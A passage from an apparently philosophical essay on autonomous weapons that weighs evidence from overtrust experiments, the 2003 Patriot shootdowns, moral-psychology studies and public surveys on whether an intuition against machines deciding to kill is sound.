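None of the advisers expressed any doubt, so the study cannot show whether participants would have trusted a hesitant machine more. It does suggest that people may distrust a machine without doubt partly because they distrust anyone who treats killing as arithmetic. Participants also distrusted the human advisers who recommended killing for the greater good, although they presumably assumed that those advisers were capable of doubt.

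PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* reports that when the stakes were high, participants credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency than a warm one, particularly when it recommended accepting harm to one person to save more. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes two experiments about an employee who refuses to help a selfish colleague, a case that most participants wouldn't call good or bad. Participants showed no general preference for a human's verdict or an AI's, so people in doubt do not automatically turn to a human.

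### A robot that guessed

What people say about trusting machines may also differ from what they do. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put people in charge of a simulated armed drone. At each of 12 destinations, participants saw eight aerial photographs, each shown for 650 milliseconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. After a robot agreed or disagreed with them, they answered and rated their confidence again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

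Beforehand, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. In fact, it could not process the photographs, and its answers were random.

In the first experiment, students sat with either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. This made no difference to how much they followed it. The second experiment took place online with a broader group of Americans.

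| | Experiment 1 (135 people) | Experiment 2 (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Identifications reversed after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to kill or withdraw reversed after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Initial confidence, where people reversed | 49 | 50 |
| Initial confidence, where people held firm | 66 | 67 |

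When the robot disagreed, participants in the second experiment did worse than chance. When it agreed, nearly everyone kept their answer, and their confidence rose by about 16 points, although its agreement carried no information. The robot's appearance hardly mattered. In the second experiment, people reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed, and 65.1% when a nonhumanoid machine disagreed through a text box.

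The confidence ratings are the most important result for the argument about doubt. Doubt made people defer to the machine, since they were more likely to give way when they had been less sure of themselves. In the first experiment, those who gave way were no more confident afterwards than before, so they still had their doubts but no longer acted on them.

Two findings are more encouraging. People reversed less often when they had first identified the target as civilians, so the robot was somewhat less likely to persuade them to kill than to persuade them not to. They also reversed more often when their first answer had been wrong, so their doubt was partly justified. Neither tendency was strong enough to prevent the fall in accuracy.

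The participants had understandable reasons to defer to the robot. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and nobody told them which answers had been correct, so they had little chance to discover that it was guessing. Deferring when unsure would have been sensible if the robot had been as good as they believed, so their mistake was doubting it too little rather than doubting themselves too much.

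Holbrook and colleagues emphasize that the task does not resemble real military targeting. It tested memory for symbols, it was not especially stressful, and the participants had no relevant expertise. A weapon that performed at random would presumably fail an army's own tests. The researchers also told participants that sparing an enemy would cost civilian lives, so withdrawing was not a safe choice for someone in doubt, and participants could not look again. The experiment therefore shows how doubt affects people who can only choose to strike or withdraw.

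To reduce overtrust, they suggest making people deliberate before they receive an AI's recommendation, or giving the recommendation only on request. Deliberating first may help, but committing to an answer first is evidently not enough. Their participants could take as long as they wanted over their initial identifications, but still abandoned most of them when the robot disagreed.

Soldiers might be more sceptical. In a survey of American service members, described in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, respondents trusted a system more when it was non-lethal, when humans supervised it, and when it seldom misidentified targets. These criteria are sensible, but a survey measures soldiers' general opinion of a system, not whether they will overrule it in a particular case. There is also a risk that nobody is checking a weapon if soldiers trust it because a human supervises it and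 the supervisor trusts it too.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its computer classifies what the radar detects, and the crew can either approve each launch or let the system fire automatically. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew believed they were under attack.

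The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly was not working, and the battery lacked much of its communications equipment, so the crew had little information apart from the computer's. The US Army had trained them to react quickly and to trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

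This is one of the clearest cases in which hesitation would probably have saved lives. A short delay would have let the computer correct itself, and no one would have needed moral insight, or even suspicion of the computer, to wait. Software could have imposed the delay just as well as a person could, for example by requiring the classification to stay the same for a few seconds before the battery could fire. But if the missile had been real, the same delay might have killed the crew.

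On 2 April, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In *Army of None*, Scharre recounts that the computer showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. There were people in the loop, but their decision to prepare the launchers had the effect of a decision to fire. Between the two shootings, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile that destroyed the radar without hurting anyone.

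In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. That approach would have suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, about four of its alarms would have been false, almost a third of the total. The crews needed to know how likely an alarm was to be false more than they needed a general readiness to doubt, because they would then have known when to doubt the software.

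The crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an aircraft after ignoring a computer that was right, and the crew that shot down the Tornado believed one that was wrong, so no fixed rule about whether to trust the machine would have saved both aircraft.

### When a doubting supervisor protects people

Holbrook and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much protection civilians can lose when a human supervisor defers to a machine. Suppose a machine wrongly recommends attacking 100 groups of civilians, and the supervisor is as good at recognising them as the students in the first experiment. She would at first disagree with about 72 of the recommendations. If she then gave way in 58% of those cases, she would stop only about 30 attacks. That number might be a little higher, since people gave way less often when they had first identified the targets as civilians.

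Sticking to her own judgment is not always right either, because the machine may be better at the task than she is. Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time and she is right 72% of the time, whether the target is an enemy or a civilian, and their errors are independent. The table shows how likely the target is to be an enemy when the machine has labelled it one.

| Share of enemies among possible targets | Supervisor also thinks "enemy" | Supervisor thinks "civilian" |
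|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 78% |
| 10% | 72% | 28% |

When half the possible targets are enemies and the supervisor and machine disagree, the machine is probably right, and a supervisor who wants the more accurate belief should change her mind. But a 78% chance that the target is an enemy is well below the earlier threshold of 95%, so she should still not allow the attack. Holbrook's participants had to answer "enemy" or "ally", so once they deferred to the machine about the photograph, they usually deferred about the missile too. A weapon's controls should separate identifying a target from authorizing an attack, so that a supervisor can stop the attack without having to claim that the machine is wrong.

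When only one in ten possible targets is an enemy, and she objects to the machine's labeling a target as an enemy, she is more likely to be right than the machine, even though she is less accurate. If she agrees with the machine, the probability that the target is an enemy is still only 72%, which is too low to justify an attack.

These figures depend on her judging for herself. If she merely repeats the machine's label, the probability that the target is an enemy stays at 90% in the first row and 50% in the second. To do better, she needs some information that the machine lacks, as Petrov did. She also needs to know how often the machine is wrong in similar conditions. Otherwise, she cannot tell whether her doubt is a reason to distrust the machine or herself.

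If she remains unsure, the outcome depends on the weapon's default, as it did with Passamonti's drone. A weapon that holds fire unless she approves protects the people below even when she is confused or has too little time. But when a battery is defending a barracks, holding fire can lead to deaths. In February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia after a software error kept a Patriot battery from tracking the missile and the battery never fired at it.

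## Where the intuition comes from and how far it is evidence

Premise 1 is that it seems wrong to give lethal authority to an agent that cannot doubt, and premise 4 is that this reaction is evidence of a sound moral principle. Psychologists and political scientists have often asked people what they think of machines that kill, but they have seldom focused on whether the machine can doubt. Their results still bear on both premises, because if people are reacting to something other than the absence of doubt, their reaction is poor evidence for a principle about doubt.

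### What people object to

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, asked Americans and Canadians to read about a US drone over Baghdad. The drone spots a man who matches the description of a known terrorist and is hiding in a crowded suburb. Half the participants read that a colonel decides to fire a missile despite the danger to bystanders, and the other half read that a computer does. In both versions, the missile misses the man and kills four children on their way to school. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how permissible it was for the colonel or the computer to make such decisions.

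The first version of the story described the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the colonel as having plenty. Those descriptions alone might have produced the result, so Bigman and Gray repeated the experiment without them. In a third experiment they put the descriptions back, but told half the participants that the missile had killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to civilians.

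| Experiment | Officer | Machine | Gap | Gap after adjusting for perceived mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike fails, text mentions compassion | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 | 0.22 |
| Strike fails, text doesn't mention it | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.12 | 0.16 |
| Strike fails or succeeds, text mentions compassion | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.63 | 0.38 |

People rated both the officer and the machine higher when the strike succeeded, but the gap between the two ratings did not detectably change. Expecting the machine to do worse was therefore not their only reason for objecting.

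The last column takes account of how participants rated the decision-maker's mind. They judged how well it could think, plan and communicate, and how much it could feel pain, happiness and fear. They rated the machine lower on thought and much lower on feeling. When Bigman and Gray adjusted for these ratings, the gap shrank by more than three-quarters each time.

An adjustment like this can't prove that the missing mind causes the objection. Someone who already thinks a computer should not fire missiles may rate it as mindless for that reason. Bigman and Gray got a weaker result when they directly changed a machine's apparent feelings, in a story about a computer that decides whether to operate on an injured child. One version of the computer had an expressive voice and said it could feel emotions. Participants thought this version could feel slightly more, but they did not find it significantly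 more acceptable to let it decide, perhaps because an emotional machine is also unnerving.

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, separately varied how they described a machine's ability to plan and act and its ability to feel. When they described the machine as better at planning and acting, their British participants judged it more as they judged a human, giving more weight to its intentions and less to the harm it did. Describing it as able to feel did not have this effect. A machine's lack of thought may therefore matter more than its lack of emotion, although neither this experiment nor the one with the expressive voice concerned weapons.

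*AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, seems at first to have found something different. In its scenario, taken from the film *Eye in the Sky*, a missile strike is about to kill terrorists preparing a suicide bombing when a child enters the blast zone. Commanders have approved the strike, and a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launches the missile or cancels. Nearly equal shares of participants thought each was obliged to launch, 80% for the drone and 83% for both the pilot and the AI.

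However, participants blamed the pilot more than the machines for cancelling the strike and less for launching it. Malle and colleagues think participants excused the pilot for following orders but did not see the machines as part of the chain of command. When the pilot had full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5 on a 100-point scale.

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different questions. A participant could think that nobody should have put CompNet in charge of a missile, but that once in charge, it should do what a good officer would do. Malle and colleagues also excluded participants who did not accept that a machine could make moral decisions, such as those who wrote "it's a machine". In the first experiment, this removed 51% of those who read about the drone and 29% of those who read about the AI. The exclusion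 was reasonable in a study of how people judge moral machines, but it left out many of the people most likely to share the intuition.

The gap appears in some medical decisions but not others. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants, mostly about unconscious patients. Participants approved less of withdrawing life support when an AI doctor made the decision than when a human did, and this remained true when the AI only recommended it. The difference disappeared when the doctor kept life support on, and in cases of active euthanasia, such as a lethal injection at the patient's request. It arose partly because participants thought the AI was less competent and less able to explain itself.

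In those experiments, people minded the machine most when it chose death for someone who had not asked to die, as an autonomous weapon does. But Bigman and Gray's participants also preferred a human to a machine when nobody died, both for granting parole and for deciding on an operation after which a child made a full recovery.

### An experiment that would isolate doubt

None of these experiments separates doubt from the other things a machine lacks. In their drone studies, Bigman and Gray asked about thought, pain and fear, but not about whether the colonel or the computer could be unsure. Zhang and colleagues came closest with a scene in which a human or machine police officer is unsure whether a man carrying a package is a known terrorist. The officer points a weapon at the man, who reaches for his identification. But the human and the machine are equally unsure, so comparing them cannot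 show whether doubt matters. The earlier experiments on hesitation and character varied doubt, but only in people.

A suitable experiment would have four groups of participants, each reading about an officer or a machine that either doubts or doesn't. The doubting officer and the doubting machine keep checking the target until impact and would break off if the evidence changed. The other two decide once and never reconsider. All four take the same time, have the same published error rate and hit the same target. Without these controls, participants might assume that whoever doubts makes fewer mistakes, and the experiment would measure their dislike of mistakes.

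If doubt is what people care about, they should rate an officer who never reconsiders almost as low as the undoubting machine, and a doubting machine almost as high as the doubting officer. If they instead rate officers at about 3 and machines at about 1.7 regardless of doubt, premise 1 is wrong about what bothers people. Doubt might also raise their rating of the officer but not of the machine, which would suggest that they don't regard a machine's checks as real doubt.

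The experiment would need about 210 people in each of its four groups. Bigman and Gray calculated that they needed 105 per group for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between two groups, and this experiment would compare two differences, which doubles the number needed to detect an effect of the same size. The researchers should also add a version in which the officer or machine is certain who the man is but unsure whether to kill him, because Almeida and colleagues care more about moral doubt than doubt about facts.

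Without such an experiment, premise 1 has only partial support. Most people do seem to find it less acceptable for a machine to decide to kill than for a human to, but nobody has shown that the machine's lack of doubt is the reason.

### When repugnance is evidence

In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines that can kill without human involvement "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant". Leveringhaus, who has his own objection to such machines, worries that statements like this rely on a "Yuck" factor. He points out that people can be disgusted by harmless things and untroubled by serious wrongs. Many people would shudder at eating a cricket but feel little about a forged safety certificate. He adds that even if a weapon deserves repugnance, it doesn't follow that the law should ban it.

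Mark Gubrud, a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), writes that almost everyone who considers machines deciding to kill finds the idea abhorrent. He proposes that this shared repugnance could be the "engine" of a global movement against autonomous weapons. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, where he makes this argument, is a personal essay that the group has not endorsed.

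Gubrud does not rely on arguments about error, because a robot that can recognise armed people might kill fewer bystanders than a 500-pound bomb dropped on the same building. If error were the main problem, he says, it would justify regulating the weapons until they improved, not banning them. He therefore prefers a new principle that machines shall not decide to kill, with an exception for guns that protect people from incoming missiles. He acknowledges that those who declared this principle did not claim that anyone could prove it.

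This may work as a political strategy, because a campaign needs supporters who feel strongly. But a feeling can be widespread and powerful without being evidence, as when a whole town is furious with an innocent man.

The bioethicist Leon Kass gave the best-known argument that repugnance can be evidence in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning. Kass conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But he held that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". His examples were incest between father and daughter, even with consent, and eating human flesh. He thought that being unable to explain fully why these are wrong is no reason to doubt that they are.

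Kass is right about that. People often recognise a wrong before they can say what is wrong with it, and few moral beliefs would survive a demand for complete justification. His difficulty is telling wise repugnance from unwise repugnance. Many white Americans once felt revulsion at marriages between Black and white people, and could have defended it in Kass's words. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that disgust is an unreliable basis for law because societies have regularly used it to exclude people they regard as contaminating. This history counts less directly against the intuition about weapons, which seems closer to fear or indignation than to disgust and doesn't single out any group of people. But it shows that the strength of a reaction is not a guide to whether it is right.

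In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls offered a more demanding way to use intuitions, which he called reflective equilibrium. A person starts with considered judgments, made calmly, with the facts in view and nothing to gain, and then looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises whichever seems less credible, and continues until the principles and judgments fit together.

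Suppose someone judges that a machine should not decide who dies, and explains this by the principle that no device may kill a person whom no human has picked out. The principle gains some support from condemning anti-personnel mines, which most states have banned. But it also condemns the homing torpedo, which few people find objectionable. She can narrow the principle to places where civilians may be present, or conclude that the torpedo is worse than she had thought. Her original intuition counts as some evidence throughout, but other judgments can outweigh it.

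Critics of reflective equilibrium object that if the starting judgments are prejudices, the method will only make the prejudices consistent. The philosopher Norman Daniels and others responded by widening the method to include all relevant knowledge, including how people came to have their intuitions. If the intuition about machines has a bad source, reflective equilibrium itself requires giving it less weight.

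### Whether its causes discredit it

A debunking argument is an attempt to show that a belief has causes unconnected to its truth. For example, someone who learns that a clock stopped yesterday no longer has a reason to believe the time it shows, though that time may happen to be right.

Peter Singer argued this way in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), using experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues. Most people would divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one, but would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Greene's brain scans showed that cases like the footbridge produce more activity in areas associated with emotion. Singer thinks our ancestors evolved a strong emotional response to pushing and hitting, but not to pulling a switch, because they lived in small groups where all violence was at close quarters. He thinks we should disregard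 the difference in our reactions, since it is morally irrelevant whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago.

This explanation does not fit the intuition about machines. It predicts that people will be least disturbed by new ways of killing that involve no physical contact, but an autonomous drone disturbs them more than an officer who fires a missile.

Greene's own later argument, in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), is a more serious challenge to treating the intuition as evidence. He compares the mind to a camera, with quick moral reactions as its automatic settings and deliberate reasoning as its manual mode. The automatic settings work well in situations for which evolution, culture or personal experience has prepared us. Greene argues that it would be a miracle if they also worked well for new problems, so we should reason those out. Hardly anyone has experience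 of drones that choose their own targets. Most people know killer robots from films such as *The Terminator*, where the machine hates humanity and rebels, and such films don't prepare them to judge software that mistakes a hoe for a rifle.

Some philosophers reject the whole approach. Selim Berker, in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), pointed out that Singer and Greene must first judge that physical closeness is morally irrelevant, which is itself an intuition that the brain scans do nothing to support. Guy Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), argued that evolution also shaped our belief that pain is bad, so this kind of argument threatens Singer's utilitarianism too. Singer replies that we know through reason, not evolution, that everyone's good matters equally, because evolution would hardly have favoured caring about strangers as much as one's own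 family. He may be right, but that principle doesn't settle whether a machine can wrong an enemy fighter by killing him.

Greene's argument survives these objections better because it is about unfamiliarity, regardless of where our reactions come from. The best reply to it is that lethal machines are less new than they look. Landowners used to protect their property with spring guns, which fired when an intruder touched a wire. Parliament largely banned them in England in 1827. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld damages for a thief who had lost part of his leg to a shotgun trap in an empty farmhouse. So people had experience of devices that kill without an operator present, and decided against them, long before AI existed. But the court's reasoning gives the intuition only limited support. It held that an owner may not do with a device what he would have no right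 to do in person, which leaves open whether a machine may kill someone whom a soldier could lawfully kill.

### Changing the words and changing the facts

A reaction is better evidence if it stays the same when only the wording changes. In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, about 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, describes a follow-up in which he gave some participants reasons to want the weapons, such as protecting American troops or working better than the alternatives. Without such reasons, participants were opposed, as in Carpenter's survey, but support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

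Carpenter criticised Horowitz's study on the blog Duck of Minerva (2016), partly over whether it measured the "public conscience" that the law of war refers to. According to Horowitz, she thought his scenarios were biased because they contained only reasons in favour of the weapons. He replied that her own survey had already established that there was opposition to them, so the useful question was what might weaken it. He also suspects that many people have no settled opinion and form one when surveyed.

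Horowitz's results do not show that the intuition is unstable, because he changed the facts as well as the wording. Protecting troops is a real benefit that a sensible person gives some weight. Someone may lie to save a life and still think lying is wrong. The same is true of a Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), in which Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons by 48% to 39%, but their opinions shifted once they imagined that another country was developing them. A rival's weapons may be a reason to build one's own, but they don't make it any less wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill.

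Two other results are better tests of the effect of wording. The gap Bigman and Gray found hardly changed when they stopped mentioning compassion. But when Malle and colleagues used the word "autonomous" only at the drone's first mention, the difference in how people blamed the drone and the pilot was no longer statistically significant. The basic objection to letting a machine decide therefore seems fairly robust to changes in wording, and more so than judgments about whom to blame afterwards.

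### Agreement between countries

Opposition to the weapons extends beyond the United States. In a poll across 26 countries in December 2018, 61% opposed them and 22% supported them, according to Human Rights Watch (2019), which coordinated the campaign that commissioned the poll. In a survey from January 2026 that was independent of any campaign, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026, *Beyond Killer Robots*) asked 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The uses ranged from studying satellite images to a system that "detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". That system was the least popular of the six in every country.

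The fully autonomous system was also the only one of the six in which AI itself destroys enemy units, so some of its unpopularity may come from the killing rather than the autonomy. The others involved jamming communications, or suggesting targets and attacks for people to consider. Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who rejected this on principle were less favourable to the fully autonomous system, but the principle had little to do with their views of military AI in general, which depended most on whether they thought AI was good for society.

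*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports an experiment on public support for autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The Peace Research Center Prague summarises the results in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* Support was higher in China, but people in all four countries responded in much the same way to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

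Agreement is strong evidence only if people reach their opinions independently, and people in all nine countries may have watched the same films. The nine-country survey did not cover Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where many people have more direct experience of military drones. If people there had the same reaction, films would be a less likely explanation for it.

### Errors and better information

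A good moral judgment should depend on morally relevant features of a case, such as the likelihood of killing the wrong person. The survey experiment *Algorithmic Aversion?* asked 999 Americans to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one for a UN-mandated operation against insurgents. Most disliked the autonomous drone at first, but support shifted quickly and significantly towards it when the researchers described it as even slightly less likely to misidentify targets. Telling respondents that commanders would take responsibility did not produce a similar shift, and there was only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition.

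This is a problem for Gubrud's view that error is not the main reason for the public's unease, and also for premise 4. People's opinions respond to accuracy, which is a relevant feature, and that makes them more reasonable. But the principle is supposed to hold even for an accurate machine.

A defender of the principle can fairly reply that participants had to pick one of the two drones, and that someone who picks the one that kills fewer innocent people may still think it wrong for a machine to decide. Purves and colleagues take roughly this view of their own objection. So the experiment shows that the objection can be outweighed, at least for many people, but it doesn't show that the objection is absent. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, likewise found that moral conviction is common among Americans but that opponents have different reasons. Some of their attitudes depend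 on results, especially on how well the weapons protect civilians.

People are less consistent about familiar weapons. Countries have used defensive guns like the Phalanx for decades without opposition, as Horowitz notes in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016). The lack of protest is partly justified, since these guns mostly shoot at missiles. But it is harder to justify objecting to a drone that chooses its targets while ignoring a torpedo that also chooses its targets and can kill a submarine's crew. The drone's unfamiliarity seems to partly explain the objection.

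People's judgments also depend on how they learn the facts. Bigman and Gray told some participants that a doctor's decisions to operate turned out well 75% of the time and a computer's 95%. When participants had to choose between the two, 72% chose the computer, compared with 7% when the success rates were equal. But when other participants read about only one of them, a success rate of 95% hardly made the computer more acceptable, even though they knew that doctors averaged 75%. If a judgment changes this much when people see two options side by side, the judgment made without the comparison deserves less weight.

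However, Carpenter's 2013 survey, as Good Authority describes it, found that service members and veterans opposed autonomous weapons even more than civilians did. Since they know more about war than most people, their opposition is some evidence that people can know war well and still have the intuition. But soldiers might also dislike being replaced, and hardly any of them had worked with such a weapon at the time. People may also act differently from how they answer a survey, as did the participants who followed a robot that was guessing.

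*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026) describes an experiment, registered in May 2026, that addresses the question more directly. Chan and Kurtis planned to ask roughly 1,500 Americans to choose between human decision-makers and an AI system, in either weapons or courts. They would first describe the AI as no better than the humans, then as 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% better, and finally as up to 100% better for those who still refused. Some of the weapons choices concern protecting civilians, and anyone who refuses even the largest improvement there must be objecting to something other than civilian deaths. The size of that group would be a useful estimate of how many people hold the intuition as a principle, though the experiment would not show whether their principle concerns doubt.

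The intuition is widespread and doesn't disappear when a strike succeeds, so it is some evidence that letting a machine choose whom to kill needs a special justification. That claim is broader than premise 4. The intuition is much weaker evidence that doubt is what the machine lacks, or that no improvement in accuracy could provide the justification.

### Self-driving cars and intended killing

If machines that make life-and-death decisions need a special justification, so might self-driving cars. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, accuses philosophers of a double standard. They object that a weapon might malfunction or be hacked, but so might a car. They doubt that a weapon can tell a fighter from a civilian, yet expect a car to understand a police officer's hand signals and drivers who break the rules. When nobody seems to be to blame for a machine's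 mistake, they treat this as a reason to ban weapons but as a problem to solve for cars. Dombrovszki concludes that such objections count against both machines or neither, not that the weapons are acceptable.

Purves and colleagues had already tried to distinguish driverless cars from autonomous weapons, arguing that cars have a peaceful purpose and would rarely face lethal choices, while weapons would face them all the time. Dombrovszki replies that the number of lethal choices is misleading, because enemy combatants are legitimate targets and only accidental civilian deaths should count. He suspects that the hostility to autonomous weapons really comes from their purpose, since people dislike things designed to kill. But he argues that a state fighting a just war is entitled to use weapons, and may use autonomous ones to protect civilians and end the war sooner.

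The fact that autonomous weapons are meant to kill partly answers the challenge. Every death a self-driving car causes is a failure that better engineering might prevent, whereas an autonomous weapon that worked perfectly would still kill people. We can ask whether those deaths were necessary, whether a soldier might have shown mercy, and whether the killing respected the victim. It is therefore consistent to welcome the car and reject the weapon. Dombrovszki's reply that combatants are legitimate targets assumes that only the target's status matters, which Sparrow denies, as do Purves and colleagues.

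The answer doesn't help with malfunctions, hacking or gaps in responsibility, which involve deaths that nobody intended. In those cases the comparison with cars mostly holds, though the risks may differ in size. Dombrovszki claims that everyone in war has an interest in a clear distinction between combatants and civilians, but the guerrillas he mentions elsewhere benefit from looking like civilians. A weapon may therefore have to identify people who are trying to deceive it, a problem that pedestrians seldom pose for a car.

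With an autonomous weapon, someone intends people to die and leaves a machine to choose which ones. This distinguishes it from a self-driving car, which is not meant to kill, and from a rifle, whose user chooses the target. A homing torpedo has both features, so anyone who relies on this distinction must either object to the torpedo too or explain why it matters less, perhaps because a warship carries no civilians and its crew can hardly surrender to a torpedo.

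Ordinary people may apply the double standard less than philosophers do. Bigman and Gray's participants rated human drivers 4.33 for making life-and-death decisions on the road and a car's computer 2.80. That gap of 1.53 is larger than the 1.28 in the first drone experiment. The stories differ too much for an exact comparison, but much of the reaction to autonomous weapons seems to be a general objection to machines making life-and-death decisions.

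Researchers could test how much of the intuition concerns intended killing by asking people about a car and a weapon. Each kills two bystanders by accident, but the weapon also kills ten enemy fighters, as its commander intended. Anyone who would accept the car, and would accept a human soldier killing the same ten fighters, but rejects the weapon is objecting to a machine choosing whom to kill. Premise 4 depends on this part of the intuition.

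## From intuition to rules on autonomous weapons

Premise 5 is that the principle behind the intuition outweighs what delegation would gain. How much weight the principle needs depends on the rule based on it. It must outweigh saving many lives to support a rule that forbids a weapon however good its record, but it needs much less weight to support a rule that requires an army to justify a weapon before using it.

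### Four rules and the premises they need

| Rule | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| Ban on weapons that target people | 1, 2, 4 and 5, with 5 holding even when the machine kills fewer innocent people |
| A human authorises each attack | 3, in the form that the person approving attacks stops some wrongful ones |
| Burden of proof on those who deploy | A weak form of 4: people's reaction to machines that kill is some evidence |
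| Permission once error rates beat human ones | None, and 5 must be false |

Justifying a ban by the intuition requires nearly the whole argument, but not premise 3, because someone who thinks that killing without doubt is wrong in itself can hold that view even if hesitation saves nobody. People can also support a ban for reasons unrelated to the intuition, such as the fear that the weapons will spread to forces that want to massacre civilians.

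Human authorisation stops wrongful attacks only if the person has time, information the machine lacks, and a weapon that holds fire unless she approves. Someone who cares about mercy can support the same rule without premise 3, because a person who must approve each attack can also spare a lawful target.

Under a burden of proof, an army that wants to use the weapon has to show that the weapon is good enough, and may not use it if the evidence is unclear. This rule would make sense even if machines might be capable of doubt and premise 5 were undecided. Leveringhaus's demand for high and proven humanitarian gains is a rule of this kind.

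The fourth rule treats hesitation as useful only if it reduces mistakes. The human error rate already includes any such benefit, so under this rule there is no reason for a separate principle to protect hesitation.

### Eight wrongful deaths against five

Suppose that in every 100 attacks, human crews wrongly kill eight people and a machine wrongly kills five. To reject the machine, someone has to believe that using it for 100 attacks does some other harm at least as bad as three wrongful deaths. If that harm is spread evenly, each attack by the machine would have to do other harm at least as bad as a 3% risk of wrongly killing someone.

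One could instead give extra weight only to the machine's mistakes, on the view that it is worse to be killed by mistake by something that could not have doubted. To favor the crews, each of the five deaths the machine causes would then have to count for more than 1.6 (8/5) of the deaths the crews cause. This is hard to believe, since a farmer loses his life either way. Spreading the weight over all the attacks is easier to defend, because Leveringhaus and Sparrow think something is lost even when the target is legitimate. But three more people would still die in every 100 attacks so that a human could do the killing.

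The comparison changes if the machine makes attacks less risky for the attacker. A commander who doesn't have to risk a pilot may attack targets he would otherwise have left alone.

| Attacks by human crews | Attacks by machine | Wrongful deaths (crews / machine) | Weight per machine attack needed to reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 8 / 5 | More than 0.03 |
| 100 | 160 | 8 / 8 | Anything above zero |
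| 100 | 200 | 8 / 10 | None |

If the number of attacks doubles, the machine kills two more innocent people than the crews did, even though it makes fewer mistakes per attack. One can then reject the machine without giving any weight to hesitation.

The last row assumes that the extra 100 attacks achieve nothing. If they shorten the war or stop attacks on a town, they may save innocent people too. They would have to save more than two for the machine to be the better choice, or more than eight if each machine attack also carries the weight of 0.03 (10 + 200 × 0.03 − 8 = 8). Commanders usually attack the most important targets first, so the extra attacks will probably do less good on average than the original ones. A rule that permits a weapon once its error rate is low enough leaves out all of this, when it should at least include total deaths.

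An army could also keep a person in charge of the better machine. If she stopped three in ten of its wrongful attacks, roughly what the students in Holbrook's first experiment would have managed, the machine would wrongly kill 3.5 people per 100 attacks instead of five. She would also block some justified attacks. So when a supervisor is available, full autonomy's five wrongful deaths have to be compared with 3.5, not eight. If the enemy jams the link to the supervisor, the comparison is with eight again.

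In practice, nobody knows the rate of wrongful killing for either the crews or the machine. Even if each wrongful attack killed exactly one person, an army would need to examine about 1,050 attacks by crews and as many by the machine to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% rate from an 8% rate by the usual statistical standard. It would also have to investigate every death honestly and ensure that the crews and the machine faced similar conditions. Armed forces that fail to count most of the civilians they kill couldn't meet this burden of proof, however good their machines were.

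### The Martens clause

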